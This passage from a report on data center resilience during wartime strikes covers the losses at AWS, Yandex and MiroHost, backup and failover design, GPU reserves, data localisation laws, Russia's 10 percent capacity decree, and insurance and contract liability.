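How much protection a site needs depends on the likely attacker. Spacing, fire walls and stored parts are worthwhile almost anywhere because they also limit ordinary accidents. A full set of barriers is justified only at higher risk. If it added 5 to 10 percent to the cost of a $1.2 billion building, the owner would spend $60 million to $120 million. Losing one hall's chillers would mean about $340 million in lost computing, so to recover the expense by preventing that loss, the barriers would need between about a one in six and a one in three chance of doing so over the life of the site. A chance that high is hard to believe for a site in Virginia but plausible for one within range of a country at war. Even there, once the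 equipment that takes longest to replace is protected, a second site may be a better investment than thicker walls.

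## Keeping services and data when a site is lost

A second site can take over only if it already has the data, enough computers to run the service and staff who have practiced the switch. Recovery plans limit how old the newest surviving copy of each service's data may be (the recovery point) and how long the service may stay down (the recovery time). A bank might accept a minute of lost data and an hour of downtime, while a training run could restart from a day-old checkpoint weeks later.

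### What customers of AWS, Yandex and MiroHost lost

According to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, the data that AWS said in September it could not restore is permanently lost. That data was held only in Bahrain or in one UAE zone. Most customers in the UAE recovered by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach, according to an AWS notice reproduced on StatusGator's *Monitoring Dashboard*.

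Customers with data in AWS's Bahrain region had a few weeks to copy it elsewhere. On March 2, a day after the first strike, AWS suggested that those who could should back up their data outside the region. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a log kept by a database company whose cloud service runs on AWS, shows only one Bahrain zone impaired on March 25. By the next day, MongoDB's customers could no longer modify their databases in Bahrain, and by April 1 they couldn't move, back up or restore them either.

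Yandex's customers had far less time, because drones hit three of its sites in four days. The company recovered 97.16 percent of the affected customer data and lost the rest. Customers who had turned on its backup tools lost nothing, according to TechRadar's *Yandex users may have lost their data for good following Ukraine strikes*. Yandex sells those tools and has a reason to blame customers who didn't use them, but the AWS losses are consistent with this account. Yandex now turns backup on by default for new virtual machines.

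Stokel-Walker reports that MiroHost's foreign reserve, which limited its losses to about one customer in twenty, had roughly doubled the company's computing capacity. The day after the strike on its Kyiv site, Olshansky told RBC-Ukraine that about 150 of his 20,000 to 25,000 customers had not moved or copied their systems, or had been unable to switch. One in twenty would be at least 1,000 customers, so most of those affected were probably back online within a day.

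| Company | Where it had other capacity | What customers lost | Who avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Nearby zones, and distant regions for customers who chose them | All data held only in Bahrain or in one UAE zone | Customers with copies elsewhere, or who made them in time |
| Yandex | Other zones in Russia | 2.84% of affected data | Customers who had turned on backup |
| MiroHost | Three other countries | Service for about one customer in twenty | Customers already running abroad or able to switch |

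These results can't be used to rank the companies because Yandex's figure is a share of data and MiroHost's is a share of customers. A small share of the data could belong to many customers.

### Why nearby zones help less against a campaign

Many databases keep three copies of their data, each in a different availability zone, and accept a change only if a majority of the copies confirm it. This rule prevents two disconnected parts of a network from making conflicting changes. The database can lose one copy and continue, but it stops accepting changes if it loses two, even if the third is intact.

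The March 1 strikes impaired two of the three UAE zones at once, so standard recovery plans failed (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). MongoDB advised customers to add copies of their databases in another region so that the copies could form a majority again.

Cloud companies put zones close together because each change to the data takes longer to copy over a greater distance. Light takes about 1 millisecond to make a round trip through 100 kilometers of fiber, but about 50 milliseconds for 5,000 kilometers, roughly the distance from the Gulf to Germany. A database that waits for a distant copy to confirm each change would be too slow for many uses. Distant copies therefore usually lag behind, and if the main site is suddenly lost, the last few seconds or minutes of data are lost with it.

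Yandex opened a zone in March 2026 so close to an existing one that data crosses between them in under a millisecond, according to Yandex Cloud (2026). The new zone has its own power supply and network, so a fire or power failure at one zone should not stop the other, but drones that can reach one can also reach the other.

A campaign quickly erodes this protection. For example, suppose a provider has five sites, a customer keeps copies at two or three of them, and the attacker disables sites at random.

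| Sites disabled | Chance of losing both of two copies | Chance of losing all of three copies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 of 5 | 10% | 0% |
| 3 of 5 | 30% | 10% |
| 4 of 5 | 60% | 40% |

According to UA.News, a person familiar with Yandex's systems said that losing one of the company's five main sites would not necessarily be critical, but losing three, the number hit in October, could threaten its core services. In Kyiv, an attack damaged another company's data center the day after missiles destroyed Datagroup's, according to Mediasat's *Russia damages another Kyiv data center, GigaCenter* (2026). Renting space in both Kyiv data centers would not have protected a customer.

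A neighboring region can fail in the same attack. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) describes how the software company tried on March 2 to move its services from the UAE to Bahrain, but critical AWS services there weren't responding. The backup region should be somewhere the likely attacker cannot reach or has strong reasons not to strike. Cloud companies sell this option, but Doug Madory of the security company Infoblox told Scientific American that many customers skip it because of the cost and complexity.

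### Copying data and model weights

Operators need backups from several earlier dates as well as a live copy in another region. If someone deletes a file or a fault corrupts it, the live copy changes too. According to 24 Kanal, Olshansky recommends keeping at least one copy disconnected from any network, which also protects it from hackers.

ITLDC's *UA2.IEV* describes how a hosting company recovered after the September 23 attack damaged its Kyiv site. The company had kept fast backups inside the data center for everyday breakdowns and a second set in separate storage. Once it decided the building was unsafe, the fast backups were of little use, so it restored its virtual servers from the second set.

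Model weights are small enough to back up easily at a second site, but the backup also needs the software, settings and safety filters that the model runs with. Training data has to be at the second site before an emergency, because moving a petabyte over a 10-gigabit-per-second link would take more than nine days.

To guard against theft, the operator should encrypt each copy of the weights and store the keys apart from it. The operator should never keep the keys only at the site it might lose.

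### Reserving computers and practicing the switch

ITLDC restored about 70 percent of its current virtual servers within two days and all of them within five, using its other sites in the European Union. An older group, less than 5 percent of the total, took longer because their backups were in a different format. Customers who rented whole physical servers needed replacement machines.

A GPU cluster has the same problem as those physical servers. Substitute GPUs are scarce, so an operator needs a contract for them before an attack. At $10 per GPU-hour, keeping 1,000 GPUs idle would cost about $88 million a year, so it makes sense to reserve only enough for essential services and, until then, use them for work that can stop immediately, such as experiments. If another company supplies the GPUs, the contract should specify how quickly that company must release them and whether any other customer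 has priority.

The reserve may be needed for much longer than in a normal outage. The recovery plan should include a spare transformer or set of switchgear stored elsewhere, which can shorten that time from two years to a month. The plan shouldn't depend on retrieving anything from the damaged building. After the strikes on Cosmonova, the authorities restricted access even for the company's staff, according to Mediasat's *Cosmonova loses its Kyiv data center for good* (2026).

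The operator and its customers should also agree on the order in which to restore services. The limits below are examples for a hypothetical AI company.

| Order | Service | Maximum data loss | Maximum downtime | What it runs on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logins, encryption keys, network settings and customer support | Minutes | Minutes | Servers always running in another region |
| 2 | Models used by hospitals and emergency services, with their safety checks | Minutes | 1 hour | Reserved GPUs |
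| 3 | Models for other customers | 1 hour | 1 day | GPUs taken from training |
| 4 | Training | 1 day | Weeks | Any suitable GPUs the company can find |

Support comes early in the order of restoration because customers need help to recover. UA.News reports that the October strikes disrupted Yandex's support service along with its other services. A service can also return in stages. Kong first restored a read-only version, so customers could fetch their existing settings but not change them.

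In 2025, Puzyrevskiy, Yandex Cloud's technology chief, said the company was the first in Russia to offer tools for practicing for infrastructure failures. A thorough test should cut off the whole region rather than a single zone, including the region's passwords and management tools, and then run real traffic from the reserve for at least a day. This can also reveal services that the reserve lacks. Yandex's newest zone, for example, opened with a limited range of services, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*.

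### Laws that keep data in one country

Some customers couldn't legally follow AWS's advice to leave the Gulf. Christian writes that government agencies, banks and healthcare providers often have to keep their data inside the country, so those customers had to wait for the local sites to recover. AWS says most customers in both regions moved, but it is unclear how many legally couldn't.

Abuwasel (2026) argues in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* that these laws also make data centers more attractive targets. Companies that want government contracts often have to store their data locally too, which puts civilian and government work in the same buildings. Bahrain is only about 50 kilometers long, so any copy kept inside the country is close to the original.

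Governments can change these rules before a crisis. In December 2022, Ukraine's cabinet approved procedures for keeping state registers and their backups in foreign data centers. Estonia keeps copies of important registers in Luxembourg, under an agreement that gives them protections similar to an embassy's. A regulator could also allow an encrypted copy abroad while the keys stay in the home country, but someone would need to be able to use those keys after an attack.

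TechRadar reports that some Russian businesses have looked at hosting in Kazakhstan since the October strikes, but Russian law bans storing citizens' personal data abroad. An AI company may face fewer limits on moving its model weights abroad than on moving its users' conversations. If so, it could run the same model in another country, but without those conversations.

### Russia's 10 percent reserve

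CNews' *Путин обязал частные ЦОДы резервировать 10% мощностей для экстренных нужд* (2026) reports that on November 2, President Vladimir Putin ordered non-state data centers to reserve 10 percent of their space and capacity. Owners may keep using the reserve until a government commission requests it, and must then hand it over within 24 hours at a price the commission caps. The commission can also approve temporary use of computers abroad if Russia's security service, the FSB, agrees.

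The order followed the strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VK. Tom's Hardware's *Putin demands Russian data centers supply capacity to the state* adds that drones had also damaged a finance ministry data center, which reportedly held tax databases. According to ServerNews, the reserve is meant to support about 900 "white list" services, which stay available when the authorities shut down mobile internet.

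Finding the capacity is difficult because commercial data centers are almost full, according to an industry source quoted by Kommersant. CNews reports that the digital ministry told operators without free space to disconnect lower-priority customers, and warned that the state could temporarily take over the sites of operators that refuse. Two operators have asked customers which racks they could give up. According to Inc. Russia, operators might also use capacity they had kept for their own breakdowns, which would make each site less reliable.

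Ten percent of the commercial market is about 8,600 racks, worth 15 billion to 20 billion rubles a year in rent. One expert estimated that renting them at a discount to customers who agree to leave at short notice would cost operators only 3 billion to 6 billion rubles. Operators receive no payment for keeping these racks in reserve, so other customers may have to pay more.

Pooling can work well for websites, payments and storage, which run on ordinary servers, but it is much less useful for large AI models. At 5 kilowatts each, the size in Kommersant's price example, 8,600 racks would have about 43 megawatts. That could power roughly 190 of NVIDIA's newest racks, but each of those needs liquid cooling and as much power as 45 ordinary racks.

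Older AI hardware is easier to place. A server from Yandex's Chervonenkis supercomputer draws about 3 kilowatts, so one could run in a 5-kilowatt rack. Servers scattered across many sites could run inference for models small enough to fit on one server, but they would lack the fast network that conventional training needs. Reserving empty racks also wouldn't supply the chips. In early November, operators didn't yet know whether the government would measure the reserve in racks, servers or processors, according to Inc. Russia.

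CNews and Klerk.ru reported that the rule would exempt data centers that companies use only for their own work, but ServerNews later reported that the authorities wanted them included. This matters for AI because companies often keep their largest clusters for themselves. The commission's own rules were still awaiting approval in late November, so the system remains untested.

A pool designed for AI would list working GPUs in large, well-connected blocks and specify which training jobs would stop to free capacity. Some of those blocks would have to be outside the attacker's reach, or the same campaign could disable the replacement site too.

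### Who bears the loss

The attacker is unlikely to pay for the damage. Abuwasel cites a 1923 ruling on telegraph cables that the US Navy cut in 1898, during the Spanish-American War. The tribunal awarded the British owner nothing because it considered cutting the cables a legitimate act of war. A data center owner might argue that an attack on a civilian site was unlawful, but would still have to find a court that could make the attacking state pay.

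Standard property and business-interruption policies often exclude war. Owners can buy political-violence insurance separately, but some of these policies cover only terrorism and sabotage, so they might not pay after a drone strike by another country's army. The owner should check that the policy explicitly covers war, includes drone and missile attacks, and pays for lost income as well as repairs.

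Even a policy that covers war may not cover every outage. Business-interruption insurance usually requires physical damage to the insured property. A strike on a distant substation, or an evacuation order, can close a data center without damaging it, and such a policy would usually not pay. Cloud customers have a similar problem because the damaged building belongs to someone else. They need cover for outages at a supplier that also includes war. Wood (2026), in *The data center risk that rarely triggers a damage-based policy*, reports that three financial regulators have addressed such outages without settling who pays.

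Insurers also have to consider how many claims one event could cause. The insurance broker Howden found that 20 US locations accounted for about 80 percent of the data center floor space hit by severe tornadoes and hail over ten years (Rosanes, 2026, *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped*). Howden says war risks are concentrated too, but insurers have no comparable ten-year record of attacks on which to base prices.

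Customers can expect some relief on their bills. AWS suspended billing in the damaged UAE region, according to Asianet Newsable's *AMZN Stock Slips 2%*, and Yandex waived all cloud charges until the end of the month, according to ServerNews. Ordinary contracts offer service credits, which are discounts for missed reliability targets. Both kinds of relief depend on what the customer pays, not what it loses, so a shop that pays $10,000 a month for cloud services and loses $100,000 a day in sales would recover very little.

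Many contracts also have a force majeure clause, which excuses a company from its obligations after events beyond its control. After the October strikes, Yandex added drone and missile attacks to the clause in its user agreement, along with major accidents at power and communications facilities, and called the change a clarification.

Courts don't always enforce such clauses. In 2017, Dubai courts ruled against an aviation company that had canceled a charter flight because Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the war in Yemen. They found that the company had promised a result and could have foreseen the disruption. Abuwasel expects courts in the region to treat cloud providers the same way and make them refund customers. That is plausible for contracts signed during a war, but less certain for those signed earlier or governed by another country's law. A refund also wouldn't replace lost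 data or sales.

Russia's reserve creates a similar dispute. The ministry plans to treat disconnections under the decree as force majeure, but a lawyer quoted by Inc. Russia says the decree itself doesn't free operators from liability for downtime. The hosting company Selectel has already changed its terms so that it can stop service immediately if the state requires it.

| Loss | Who usually bears it | What could shift the cost |
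|---|---|---|
| Buildings and racks | The owner | Political-violence insurance that includes war |
| The operator's lost income | The operator | Business-interruption cover whose conditions the outage meets |
| The customer's lost sales | The customer | Cover for war damage at a supplier |
| Fees for an unusable service | Depends on the contract | Service credits, a waiver or a court-ordered refund |
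| Data with no other copy | The customer | Very little, since money may not recreate it |

### A checklist for judging a recovery plan

These questions apply to operators and their customers. Several resemble the ones ITLDC recommended after losing its Kyiv site.

| Question | Good answer | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the nearest copy the same attacker can't reach? | In a distant region, with a recent successful test restore | In another zone of the same region |
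| How much recent work could be lost? | A measured time for each service | "The data is backed up" |
| What will the service run on? | Specific computers under contract for months | Rented GPUs, to be found after the attack |
| Can staff switch without the lost site? | Yes, with keys, settings and trained deputies elsewhere | Only one person knows how |
| What did the last rehearsal cover? | A whole region, with real traffic | One zone, or a discussion on paper |
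| Which services return first? | An order agreed with customers | Every service has top priority |
| Is it legal to use the distant copy? | Written permission from the regulator | Lawyers will decide during the emergency |
| When could the damaged site return? | Dated estimates and a list of spares | An estimate that assumes no further strikes |
| Who pays after an attack by a state? | A policy that names war and covers supplier outages | A general property policy |
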